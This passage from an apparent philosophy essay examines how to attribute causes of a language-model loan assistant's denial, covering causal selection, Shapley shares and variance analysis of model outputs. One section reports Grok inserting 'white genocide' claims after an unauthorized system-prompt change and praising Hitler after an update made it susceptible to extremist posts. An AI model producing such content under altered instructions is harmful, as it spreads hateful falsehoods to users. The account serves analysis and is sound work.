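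Statement 7's claim that an attribution follows a convention stands. Its conclusion that the attribution therefore "does not report a fact" requires the stronger claim that all conventional attributions are equally good. Suppose a loan officer blames a denial on the applicant's surname, but a test shows that changing the surname leaves P(deny) at 0.55 and that, with the same random draw, the answer is still "deny". If all attributions were equally good, the officer's would be as good as that of the engineer, who blames the income figure, but by ordinary standards the officer is wrong.

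Westerhoff's definition of Causal Idealism, taken literally, would support the stronger claim. One observer's projection would be enough to make something a cause, so the surname would have caused the denial as soon as the officer thought it had. But his argument for emptiness depends only on the other half of the definition, that nothing is a cause unless somebody projects a causal relation. According to Jake Davis in the IABS abstracts, Westerhoff has elsewhere developed a Madhyamaka reply to relativism, on which truth depends on minds but is still sufficiently objective.

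Feng can't accept the stronger claim either, because his advice to ask which conditions matter is pointless unless some answers are better than others. The claim also doesn't fit Nāgārjuna's verse about conditions, at least as Garfield reads it, since the verse separates conditions from non-conditions by whether the effect comes from them. Without the stronger claim, the advice in statement 8 to stop looking for the cause applies only to a cause with a power of its own.

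### What a defender of Feng can still say

A defender can reply that the smaller piece of advice is still useful. If Garfield is right that people naturally credit causes with independent powers, then a report that "the model" denied the loan may lead readers to imagine that the model has such a power, even if the author didn't mean that. A list of conditions is less likely to mislead them in this way. Garfield holds that any claim of a causal link can be restated as an equivalent claim about conditions, so the engineers would lose no information by listing conditions instead.

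The defender can also insist that no attribution is final. The bank chose to describe the case in terms of income, model version and draw, and another description might reveal other dependencies. If Westerhoff is right, we have no fundamental description to check them all against. An intervention theorist can accept this, because testing the income figure only requires that it be distinct enough to change while the rest stays fixed.

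The defender may still call the engineer's finding that the income figure caused the denial a "convention". But the officer's claim about the surname fails the test set by that same convention, so calling the finding a convention is not by itself a reason to treat it as less than a fact.

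## Whether picking one cause among many is arbitrary

The income figure, the model version and the draw of 0.50 all pass the but-for test, so the bank must still decide what to put in its letter to the applicant. A letter listing all three would be accurate, but most people expect a letter to give one reason. Philosophers use the term causal selection for naming one cause and treating the others as background. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), most philosophical discussions conclude that the choice depends in some way on people's purposes, but philosophers disagree about whether this makes it arbitrary.

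### Mill and Lewis on "the cause"

The classic argument that picking one cause is arbitrary comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*. In his example, a person eats a dish and dies, and people say that the dish was the cause. But the death also required a particular constitution and state of health, and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. Mill holds that the real cause is all of these conditions together, and that philosophically we have no right to call any one of them the cause.

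Mill partly explains why we single out one cause anyway. The person's constitution had lasted for years, whereas eating the dish was an event that completed the set of conditions, and death followed at once. In the loan example, the weights had been on a disk for months and the draw came last, so by this habit we would call the draw the cause. But Mill denies that we follow this rule or any other consistently, and he calls our way of choosing "capricious". We say that an army was surprised because a sentinel had left his post, although the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy. When a chairman's casting vote decides a question, we may call the chairman the cause of everything that follows because we want to hold one person responsible, even though we know that the casting vote contributed no more than any other vote on the winning side.

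The philosopher David Lewis, who developed an influential counterfactual theory of causation in the 1970s, declined to explain how people pick one cause among many. He wrote that he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination". His theory treats every cause of an event as equally a cause, so he would say that the denial had at least three causes, while Mill would say that it had one cause with several parts. Both views imply, without any argument about essences, that a letter naming only the income figure would leave out factors of equal standing.

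### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré find more order in how people pick causes. They argue that people tend to name either a condition that is abnormal in the circumstances or a voluntary human act. People don't normally call oxygen the cause of a house fire, but if oxygen leaks into part of a factory that is kept free of it and a fire starts, they will call the oxygen the cause. People also tend to stop looking for earlier causes once they find a free and deliberate act. If a clerk had lowered the applicant's income figure to get the loan refused, we would name the clerk and not ask why the model gave income so much weight.

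Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give a psychological explanation of the first of these tendencies. They suggest that when something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place, and call the abnormal factor a cause if the outcome would then have been different. People seldom imagine a normal factor replaced by an abnormal one, so they overlook normal factors that mattered just as much. "Abnormal" here includes anything that is statistically unusual, breaks a moral or institutional rule, or departs from how a machine is supposed to work.

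They tested this with a questionnaire that 3,422 people completed, including 327 who said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. One of its stories describes a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire isn't. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Each participant rated one statement, either that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit or that the black wire's did, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. The philosophers also rated the red wire higher, averaging 5.3 for the red and 3.5 for the black.

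The short circuit depended on the two wires in exactly the same way, so the equations cannot explain the difference. Blame is also an unlikely explanation, because people don't blame wires. In another story from the study, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist approves it properly, and the patient recovers. Participants again rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, by an average of 3.9 to 2.5, although there was no harm to blame anyone for. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, however, so participants on the whole did not agree that even the doctor had caused the recovery.

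The evidence on unusual behavior is more contested. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments on judgments about people. It argues that the consensus about statistical norms is seriously mistaken and proposes that these judgments are tied to responsibility. If that is right, there is a stronger case that rule-breaking affects our judgments than that rarity does, at least when the candidate causes are people.

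Hitchcock and Knobe also argue that picking the abnormal factor as the cause is useful, because it usually directs attention to the thing most worth changing. A student who fails a test would have avoided the grade if a lion had eaten the teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought will help her with the next test. An electrician who moves the red wire back restores the machine to its design, but moving the black wire instead may create a new fault.

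In the loan example, suppose the bank's risk department has to approve every new version of the model, and someone installed the current version last night without approval. The applicant's income is ordinary for the bank's customers, and a draw of 0.50 is no more unusual than any other, so the weights are the abnormal factor. If instead the bank had approved the version but a typing error had lowered the income figure, the input would be the abnormal factor. The probabilities and the draw are the same in both cases, so the choice of cause depends on information that is not in the causal model.

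### Rare causes and common causes

Whether people prefer the unusual factor also depends on how the factors combine. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, reviews experiments in which participants favored the rarer of two factors if the outcome needed both, and the more common one if either would have been enough. He concludes that selection follows regular patterns and is not capricious, as Mill had thought. One formula that fits many of the results, from Icard and colleagues, gives each factor C a strength:

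strength of C = P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S

N is the probability that removing C would have prevented the outcome. S is the probability that adding C where it was absent would have produced the outcome.

Suppose that a fire needs both lightning, which occurs on 10 percent of occasions, and dry leaves, which are present on 90 percent. Removing either would have prevented the fire, so N is 1 for both. Introducing lightning produces a fire whenever the leaves are dry, so S is 0.9 for lightning, and likewise 0.1 for the leaves. The strength of the lightning is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and that of the leaves is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If either factor alone had been enough, N would be 0 and S would be 1 for both, so each factor's strength would equal how often it occurs.

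If each factor can take only its actual value and one alternative, the loan example has both structures, depending on the draw. At a draw of 0.50, a denial needs both the actual weights and the actual input, while at 0.15 either is enough. Suppose 90 percent of applications show an income like this applicant's, and the new version has handled only 10 percent of them.

| | Draw 0.50 | Draw 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
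| Strength of the weights | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Strength of the input | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The same formula therefore selects the new version in the first case and the low income in the second. Woodward gives a reason for this apparently odd result. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, a health service that wants to prevent deaths should start with the more common one. If a result needs two ingredients and one is nearly always present, someone who wants to produce the result should supply the other.

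The formula doesn't match every judgment people make. In one set of animations, two balls had to get past barriers to push a third ball through a gate. When the barriers stopped both, the formula predicted that people would name the ball that was usually stopped, but they chose each ball half the time.

Some causal judgments also seem not to depend on norms or frequencies. Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not, however often either of them throws rocks and whether they have permission. Woodward cites experiments, unpublished when he wrote, in which participants gave the factor that produced the effect the highest possible rating and the backup a rating of zero, regardless of how common each was. He argues that selecting among causes is only one kind of causal judgment, and that evidence that it depends on norms does not show that all causal claims do. Feng's claim that attribution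 follows a convention is therefore much more plausible for "the new version was *the* cause" than for "the new version was *a* cause".

### The factor that actually varied

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, looks for a basis for picking out one cause that does not depend on anyone's norms. Geneticists usually name genes as causes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the cell is just as necessary. Critics call this a bias, but Waters answers that some factors actually make a difference while others only could have made one.

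Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, describes Waters's example of classic experiments on the eye color of fruit flies. Many changes could have altered the color, such as the absence of a protein. But in the flies the experimenters studied, the only relevant factor that varied was one gene, and it fully explained the variation in color. Waters concludes that the gene was the actual difference maker in that population, regardless of what the geneticists were interested in.

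Which cause made the difference to the loan decision depends on the population of cases being compared. If the bank runs this one application through the current version a hundred times, only the draw varies, so it accounts for every difference between the denials and the approvals. If the bank reruns the application on both versions with the recorded draw, only the weights vary. Among one day's applicants, incomes and draws both vary, so there is no single difference maker.

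Northcott accepts that once we have chosen a population, the facts determine what made the difference in it. He objects that choosing a population not only specifies the effect we want to explain but also restricts which values of the possible causes we consider. The protein was also a cause of eye color, and we leave it out only because every fly in the laboratory had it, so choosing the population partly determines which cause we pick.

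This is a good objection to the claim that the facts alone determine which factor is the cause, but it does not make the choice arbitrary. If a bank compares a hundred runs of the same application, income is the same in every run, so the bank cannot truthfully report that income made the difference among them.

### Stable and specific causes

Another approach ranks causes by how useful it is to know about them. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) describes several ways in which causal relationships differ. One is stability, the extent to which a relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. A weakened immune system, for example, may not kill anyone by itself, but it can in combination with any one of many infections.

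In the loan example, we can measure stability by counting the draws in which a factor would change the answer. The higher income reverses the denial over a range of 35 percentage points, and returning to the earlier version reverses it over a range of 25, from 0.30 to 0.55. By this measure, the claim about income is more stable than the claim about the version. But this is only one measure, and someone has to decide which background changes to include. Knobe argues in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* that people's judgments of stability are closely tied to their value judgments about those background conditions.

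Woodward also asks whether the description of a cause contains irrelevant detail. If any income below 30,000 would have led to the denial, "an income below 30,000" describes the cause better than "an income of 24,310". For the same reason, "the input" is a poor answer to an applicant who could change only one line of it.

A cause is specific if its many possible values produce many different effects. The power switch on a radio determines only whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which station we hear. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, uses this idea to separate biological causes that instruct a process from those that only permit it. A protein may trigger the growth of an entire body part without determining its form. Similarly, switching on a server lets a model answer, while the prompt affects whether the answer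 is a poem or a recipe. Specificity helps less with the loan, because the income figure, the version and the draw can each only switch the answer between two words.

The following table applies the rules to one version of the case, in which someone installed the new model last night without permission, the applicant's income is common, and the draw is 0.50.

| Rule | Factor it names |
|---|---|
| The last event before the answer | the draw |
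| The factor that broke a rule | the weights |
| The factor that varied over a hundred runs of this application | the draw |
| The factor that can change the answer over the widest range of draws | the input |

### Different contrasts have different causes

Much of this disagreement arises because the question is incomplete. As Lee and colleagues pointed out, a "why" question needs an alternative to compare against. Suppose the applicant is a woman who also submitted the same application the day before, when the earlier version was still in use. Her draw was 0.40, above that version's threshold of 0.30, so the assistant answered "approve". An hour after today's denial, a man with the higher income applied. His draw was 0.35, above his threshold of 0.20, so the assistant approved his loan.

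"Why did it deny her today and not yesterday?" has one answer, the change of version. The earlier version would have approved her loan even with today's draw of 0.50, and the current version would have denied it even with yesterday's draw of 0.40. "Why did it deny her and not him?" has a different answer, the difference in their incomes. The same version handled both applications, and if they had exchanged draws, the assistant would still have denied her loan and approved his. An engineer who blames the version and a loan officer who blames the income do not contradict each other.

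A contrast can leave more than one factor. Suppose yesterday's draw had been 0.60 instead of 0.40. The current version would have approved the application with that draw, and the earlier version would have approved it with today's draw. The denial would then have required both the new version and the lower draw, so the bank could not accurately name either one alone as the reason for the change from yesterday.

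People's interests still determine which contrast they ask about, but Woodward doesn't think this threatens objectivity. He discusses a common example in which a gardener, Jack, fails to water some plants and they die. The Queen didn't water them either, and they would have lived if she had, yet people name only Jack as the cause. Watering was his job, so it makes sense to ask "why did Jack not do what he was supposed to do?" but not to ask the same about the Queen.

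Choosing a question for a reason would be arbitrary only in a weak sense, but a bank can take advantage of the freedom to choose. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down probably wants to know what she could change, or whether it treated her like other people. If the bank tells her, truthfully, that it updated its model last night, it is answering a question that only its engineers were asking.

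### xAI's two statements about Grok

Companies face this choice in public when their models produce something harmful. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated company policy. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, we would expect people to name this change as the cause because it was recent and broke a rule.

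In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI said the root cause was an update to code upstream of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. It also said it had run experiments to find the responsible lines in the bot's instructions. One line it identified was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

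Both statements explain why Grok behaved this way then and not shortly before. If the weights stayed the same, something else must have caused the change, and experimenting with the instructions is a sensible way to find it. But instructions affect a model's output only through its weights. Why this model responded to those lines by praising Hitler is a separate question, and answering it would require giving the same instructions to a different model. "Independent of the underlying language model" is therefore a reasonable description of what changed, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the model contributed nothing.

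The choice of cause also suited xAI. It had launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week as the July incident and had an obvious interest in keeping the model's reputation separate from the bot's. In May, blaming an unauthorized change drew attention to whoever had made it and away from the lack of a check that would have stopped it. xAI did acknowledge that gap in its remedies, which included a review process for prompt changes, publication of the prompts and round-the-clock monitoring. None of this makes its causal claims false, but users who wanted to avoid a third incident had more reason to ask what the first two had in common than what had changed just before each.

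### How courts treat several causes

Courts need a test for causation because they must decide who pays. In common-law countries, they usually apply the but-for test and then ask whether the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause, meaning that it was closely enough connected with the harm, often because the harm was foreseeable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not require a court to find a single cause. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Under Article 13, a company cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce it if the injured person was at fault. Article 10 allows a court to presume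 a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so being refused a loan would not by itself give the applicant a claim.

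## Whether contributions can be divided into shares

A court that holds two companies jointly and severally liable doesn't have to work out how much of the damage each one caused. A loan applicant might still ask how much each cause contributed to a denial. The bank could reply that the applicant's income accounted for 60 percent and the new version of the model for 40 percent, which sounds more informative than a list of causes. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility cannot provide such shares, because they need not add up to 1. If no other method can provide them, Feng's claim that the network is "indecomposable" would be right in at least one sense.

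### Bricks, mortar and forces

The classic argument against such figures comes from genetics. In 1969, the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that because IQ was highly heritable, the gap in average scores between black and white Americans had to reflect genetic differences. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), traced such claims to a general confusion about causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. He concluded that when causes interact, nobody can assign amounts to the causes of an individual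 event.

The philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010) that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's law, each without knowing the other, and then add the two. If gravity pulls the particle down with a force of 3 units and electricity pulls it down with a force of 1, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. But acceleration is also force divided by mass, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the force and how much to the mass, because causes that multiply rather than add don't have separate shares.

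The weights and the input might seem to be a clear case of bricks and mortar, because neither produces an answer without the other. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, thinks that this reasoning depends on an unstated choice. People who say that genes and environment can't have shares in a plant's height are imagining a plant with no genes, or with no environment at all. Either would have a height of zero, so each factor is responsible for the whole height and neither for more than the other. The result is different if we compare one breed with another and one fertilizer with another. Northcott defines the strength of a cause C as

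E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

where E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual value of the cause, C₀ is a chosen alternative and W is the background, which stays fixed. By this measure, breed and fertilizer can differ in strength even for a single plant. But there is no one correct figure for either, because the figure depends on the alternative and the background.

### The part that belongs to neither factor

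Suppose the bank starts from the application with the higher income and the earlier version of the model, so that P(deny) is 0.05. Restoring the actual input, and nothing else, raises it to 0.30, an increase of 0.25. Restoring only the actual weights raises it to 0.20, an increase of 0.15. If the two effects simply added up, restoring both would give 0.45. It actually gives 0.55, so a further 0.10 appears only when both are present. We can write the whole table as one equation:

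P(deny) = 0.05 + 0.25i + 0.15w + 0.10iw

Here i is 1 for the actual input and 0 for the other one, and w is 1 for the actual weights and 0 for the other ones. The last term is an interaction, so the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. The lower income adds 0.25 to the probability of denial under the earlier version and 0.35 under the current one.

In genetics, a norm of reaction is a table of what each genotype becomes in each environment. Lewontin wanted his colleagues to study these tables instead of calculating shares, and gave the example of fruit fly larvae raised at three temperatures. The genotypes repeatedly changed rank in survival rate from one temperature to the next.

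The equation shows exactly what each change would do in each situation, which goes against Feng's claim that nobody can take the network apart. But it doesn't determine how to divide the 0.10 between the input and the weights. The input's share of the total rise of 0.50 is 0.25 if we restore it before the weights and 0.35 if we restore it after them.

Even the size of the interaction depends on what we measure. At a temperature of 1, the model's score for "deny" is 0.20 higher than its score for "approve" when the probability of "deny" is 0.55, and 2.94 lower at the baseline probability of 0.05. The input alone adds 2.10 to this difference in scores, the weights alone add 1.56, and both together add 3.15, which is 0.51 less than the sum of their separate effects. So for the same model and answers, the two factors reinforce each other when we measure probabilities but partly offset each other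 when we measure scores.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain among people who cooperate. To apply it to causes, we first choose a baseline, a set of alternative values for all the factors. We then switch the factors to their actual values one at a time, note how much the outcome changes at each switch, and average the results over every possible order. For n factors, the share of factor k is

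φₖ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S and k) − v(S)]

The sum is over all n! orders, S is the set of factors that come before k in an order, and v(S) is the outcome when the factors in S have their actual values and the rest have their alternative values.

Two factors can be added in two orders. The input adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.30. The weights add 0.15 if they come first and 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 if they come second, so their share is 0.20. The shares add up to the full rise of 0.50, and the rule gives each factor half of the interaction. The bank could get its 60 and 40 percent this way. The same calculation on the model's scores gives 59 and 41 percent, so the choice of scale hardly matters in this case.

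These are shares of a probability, but the applicant received a word, which also depended on the random draw of 0.50. To include the draw as a third factor, let the outcome be 1 for "deny" and 0 for "approve", and suppose the alternative draw is 0.70. Each factor is then a but-for cause of the denial, and the answer becomes "deny" only when the last of the three factors is switched. Each factor is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

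Now suppose the alternative draw is 0.10, so that either the actual weights or the actual input is enough for a denial. The table shows how much each factor changes the outcome in each order.

| Order of switching | Weights | Input | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights, input, draw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| weights, draw, input | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| input, weights, draw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| input, draw, weights | 1 | 1 | −1 |
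| draw, weights, input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| draw, input, weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The draw gets a negative share because 0.50 was better for the applicant than 0.10 would have been. Negative shares can also arise without Shapley's rule. If electricity pushed the particle up with a force of 1 while gravity pulled it down with a force of 3, gravity would account for 150 percent of the resulting acceleration and electricity for −50 percent.

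The draw was 0.50 and the model was the same in both calculations, but the draw's share changed from 1/3 to −1/3 because the baseline changed. The bank could avoid choosing an alternative draw by averaging over all the possible ones. The input would then get 0.475, the weights 0.425 and the draw 0.05. But the bank would still have to choose which other application and which other version to use.

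### Fair division and causal explanation

Defenders of the Shapley value can point to a proof that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the total change.
- A factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing.
- Two factors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- If an outcome is the sum of two other outcomes, each factor's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

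The rule also agrees with Lewontin and Sober in the cases where they accept shares. When factors don't interact, each adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its share. The rule can also handle interactions. The baseline is less of a problem when someone has asked a definite question. For the applicant who was approved yesterday and denied today, the baseline is yesterday's run. The weights then get the whole share and the draw gets nothing, which fits the earlier finding that the change of version explains the reversal. If yesterday's draw had been 0.60 instead of 0.40, the weights and the draw would get 1/2 each.

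Sometimes people also have to divide something, as when two departments of the bank must split the cost of compensating the applicant. They need figures that add up to the whole, and they would want a rule that treats like cases alike. Shapley designed his rule for such problems. The man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks can agree to split their pay equally, even though nobody can say how much of the wall each one built.

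This defence is convincing for dividing a bill but weaker for explaining an answer, because the conditions are about fairness and a set of weights is not owed a fair share. The equal split of the 0.10 comes from the third condition, and no experiment on the assistant could show whether that split was right or wrong.

The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the factors. Suppose the applicant has two jobs, and a higher salary from either would have brought approval. With an alternative draw of 0.70, a bank that treats income as one factor gives it 1/3. A bank that treats the two salaries as separate factors gives each 1/4. Income's total share then rises to 1/2, and the weights and the draw fall to 1/4 each, even though the assistant and the application are the same.

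Very different systems can also have the same shares. In one assistant, the lower income might always add 0.30 to the baseline probability of 0.05, and the new version might always add 0.20. In another, the lower income might add only 0.15 alone and the new version only 0.05 alone, but the two together might add 0.50. Shapley's rule gives 0.30 to the input and 0.20 to the weights in both. Yet a higher income would lower the probability of denial from 0.55 to 0.25 in the first assistant and to 0.10 in the second. An applicant can't work out the effect of a higher income from the shares and needs the table.

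Researchers who study individual words in a prompt face the same choices. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, describe SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, as an additive method that uses only a system's inputs and outputs. They note that scores for individual tokens can be unstable under paraphrase and can depend on how the researcher alters the text. Their own method compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. They calculate the second probability by averaging over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The user therefore does not have to pick a replacement word, but the baseline comes from the model, so two models may be judged against different alternatives.

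### Shares of variation

Scientists who accept that they can't divide one person's height often divide the variation in height across a population instead. The standard method, the analysis of variance, splits each individual's distance from the average into four parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the individual's height and μ is the average for everyone. G is the average for people with the same genes, E is the average for people in the same environment, GE is the interaction, and e is the remainder. Squaring and averaging each part across the population gives its share of the variance. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question from the original, and that people had made the substitution "almost without noticing it".

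We can do the same for the loan assistant. Suppose the bank runs each of the four combinations of weights and input equally often with fresh draws, and counts a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. The draw then accounts for 83 percent of the variance in the answers, the input for 11 percent, the weights for 5 percent and the interaction for 0.3 percent. Someone who knew the version and the application, but not the draw, would therefore still be very uncertain about each answer. This doesn't mean that the draw was 83 percent responsible for the applicant's denial. The interaction accounts for almost none of the variance, although it made up a fifth of the rise from 0.05 to 0.55. Lewontin warned that a small interaction in an analysis of variance is poor evidence that the factors don't interact.

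If the bank retires the earlier version, the weights no longer vary, so their share falls to zero, although they affect each answer as much as before. Removing this source of variation raises the total variance from 0.199 to 0.234, because the current version's probabilities are closer to one half and its answers are harder to predict. Lewontin used a similar example to show that we cannot work out from the shares how much variation would remain if we removed one of its sources.

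Lewontin concluded from this that a trait can have a heritability of 100 percent in one population and still change completely when the environment changes. Otherwise, doctors could never treat inherited disorders of metabolism. The philosopher Neven Sesardic has opposed Lewontin on these matters, and Oftedal (2005) suggests in *Heritability and Genetic Causation* that the two have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes.

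### Variation in the output of real models

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to language models in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on every model, for a total of 12,000 responses. Some prompts used a distinct strategy, such as telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Others changed the basic request only slightly, for example by adding spelling mistakes. An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

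For originality, the prompt accounted for 36.43 percent of the variance, the model for 40.94 percent, and differences between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model for 10.56 percent. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for the other 12.07 percent. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4.22 percent for the prompt, 51.25 percent for the model and 33.70 percent for repeated runs. Haase and colleagues attribute the variation between runs mainly to sampling, but acknowledge that server load and unannounced changes by the provider may also contribute.

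Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, kept the instructions fixed and varied the text. They gave seven models the question-and-answer portions of 1,946 calls between large American companies and financial analysts. Each model rated every transcript on 13 measures at a temperature of zero. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance in the scores came from differences the models agreed on between transcripts. Another 33.4 percent came from some models scoring higher overall than others, and the remaining 32.2 percent came from models responding differently to particular transcripts.

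These averages hide large differences between tasks. The transcript accounted for 74 percent of the variance in ratings of how positive the managers sounded, but only 13 percent in ratings of integrity. It accounted for 4 percent when the models had to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. Boustanifar and Mansouri had expected the models to agree most on this measure, because they had given them an explicit rule.

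Other researchers have found very different shares for the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 responses from AI systems were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. Messing also found that the prompt accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typing errors, extra spaces and other changes that preserve a question's meaning could account for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly.

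| Study and outcome | Prompt | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 36.43% | 40.94% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 4.22% | 51.25% |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri, 13 measures | did not vary | 33.4% |
| Messing, safety ratings | under 0.5% | 43.8% |
| Messing, MMLU | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues, correct answers | up to about 50% | one at a time |

### Why the percentages don't transfer

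The studies' findings are compatible because they divide different totals. Romanou and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so none of the variance could come from differences between models. They also ran each prompt only once, so they treat the prompt's share as an upper limit that may include some randomness. Messing divided the variance of an average score, not of single answers. In the safety test, repeated runs differed widely on individual items, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average, where they accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance. The scale also affected the shares. When Messing repeated the MMLU analysis on a scale like that of the model's scores, the prompt's share rose from 2.7 to 6.1 percent.

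The choice of prompts matters just as much. In the plastic bottle study, slightly altered prompts produced about the same originality as the basic request, and the gains came from prompts with a distinct strategy. If the researchers had used only slight alterations, the prompt's share would have been much smaller. None of their prompts asked for a specific number of ideas, which helps explain the 4.22 percent. If one had asked for five ideas and another for fifty, the prompt would probably have accounted for most of the variance in the count.

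The prompts also affect how much the models appear to differ. The variance between models was 0.112 when the prompt told them they were the most creative person on the planet, and 0.037 with the basic request. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh with others. Lewontin described the same dependence in genetics, where the share due to genes changes with the mix of environments.

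A measurement of one model can depend on which other models are in the study. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models questions from an international survey of values. For each model and question, they added the variation between runs to the variation between prompts and divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. This ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which they treat as a sign that noise outweighs any real difference in values. But replacing some of the models with others whose answers were further apart would increase the spread and lower the ratio for the remaining models, even though their own answers had not changed.

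Choosing a more representative sample would help only if there were one correct population to represent. *Diversity and its causes* considers whether the standard mix of genotypes and environments should be an even one, one that suits the researcher's interests or one that history happens to have produced. Researchers studying language models face a similar choice, since they could weight every prompt equally or by how often people use it. The population of models also changes, as companies release new ones every few months.

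These studies are useful because people who test models choose from a known set of prompts, judges and questions, and need to know where their errors come from. Lewontin's view that simple analyses of variance had no use at all in human genetics would therefore be too harsh if applied here. Messing used a small trial to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on more questions, more prompts or more repeated runs, and at larger budgets this roughly halved the error in the estimated MMLU score.

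The percentages are a poor guide to what to change. Northcott imagines a field in which fertilizer accounts for far more of the variation in plant height than breed does. But a farmer who can afford only one change would gain 3 units of height from a slightly better mix of fertilizers and 5 from switching to the best breed. A company that wants more original ideas from a model faces the same problem. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet greatly improved the originality of Gemma 3 27B's ideas but did little for Llama 3.3 70B, and the 36.43 percent is the same whichever model the company uses.

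## Whether the random draw is a cause

Suppose the bank wants to know whether income mattered, so it runs the application once more with the higher income, and the assistant answers "deny" again. The engineer can't conclude that income made no difference, because the second run used a new random draw, and the assistant denies the application in 20 percent of runs even with the higher income. An "approve" wouldn't have shown that income mattered either, since the assistant approves the original application in 45 percent of runs. At a temperature of zero the assistant makes no random draw, so a single rerun would show whether income mattered, apart from small variations that come from the machines.

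The applicant wants to know what the assistant would have answered on that one occasion if her income had been higher. Nobody can tell her without assuming either that the draw would have been 0.50 again or that it might have been a different number. Researchers disagree about which to assume, and the choice affects whether the draw counts as a cause.

### Keeping the noise and changing the text

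Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, imagine asking a model for its favorite color. It answers that it likes blue, the color of the sea. How would the answer have continued if the model had said "purple"? If we replace the word and let the model carry on, we change both the word and the luck. To change only the word, they write the sampling step as a fixed rule and put all the randomness into separate noise values:

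next token = argmaxₜ [log P(t) + gₜ]

Here P(t) is the probability of token t, and argmax picks the token with the largest sum. The program draws a random noise value gₜ separately for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. This rule, the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with probability exactly P(t), so users would notice no difference.

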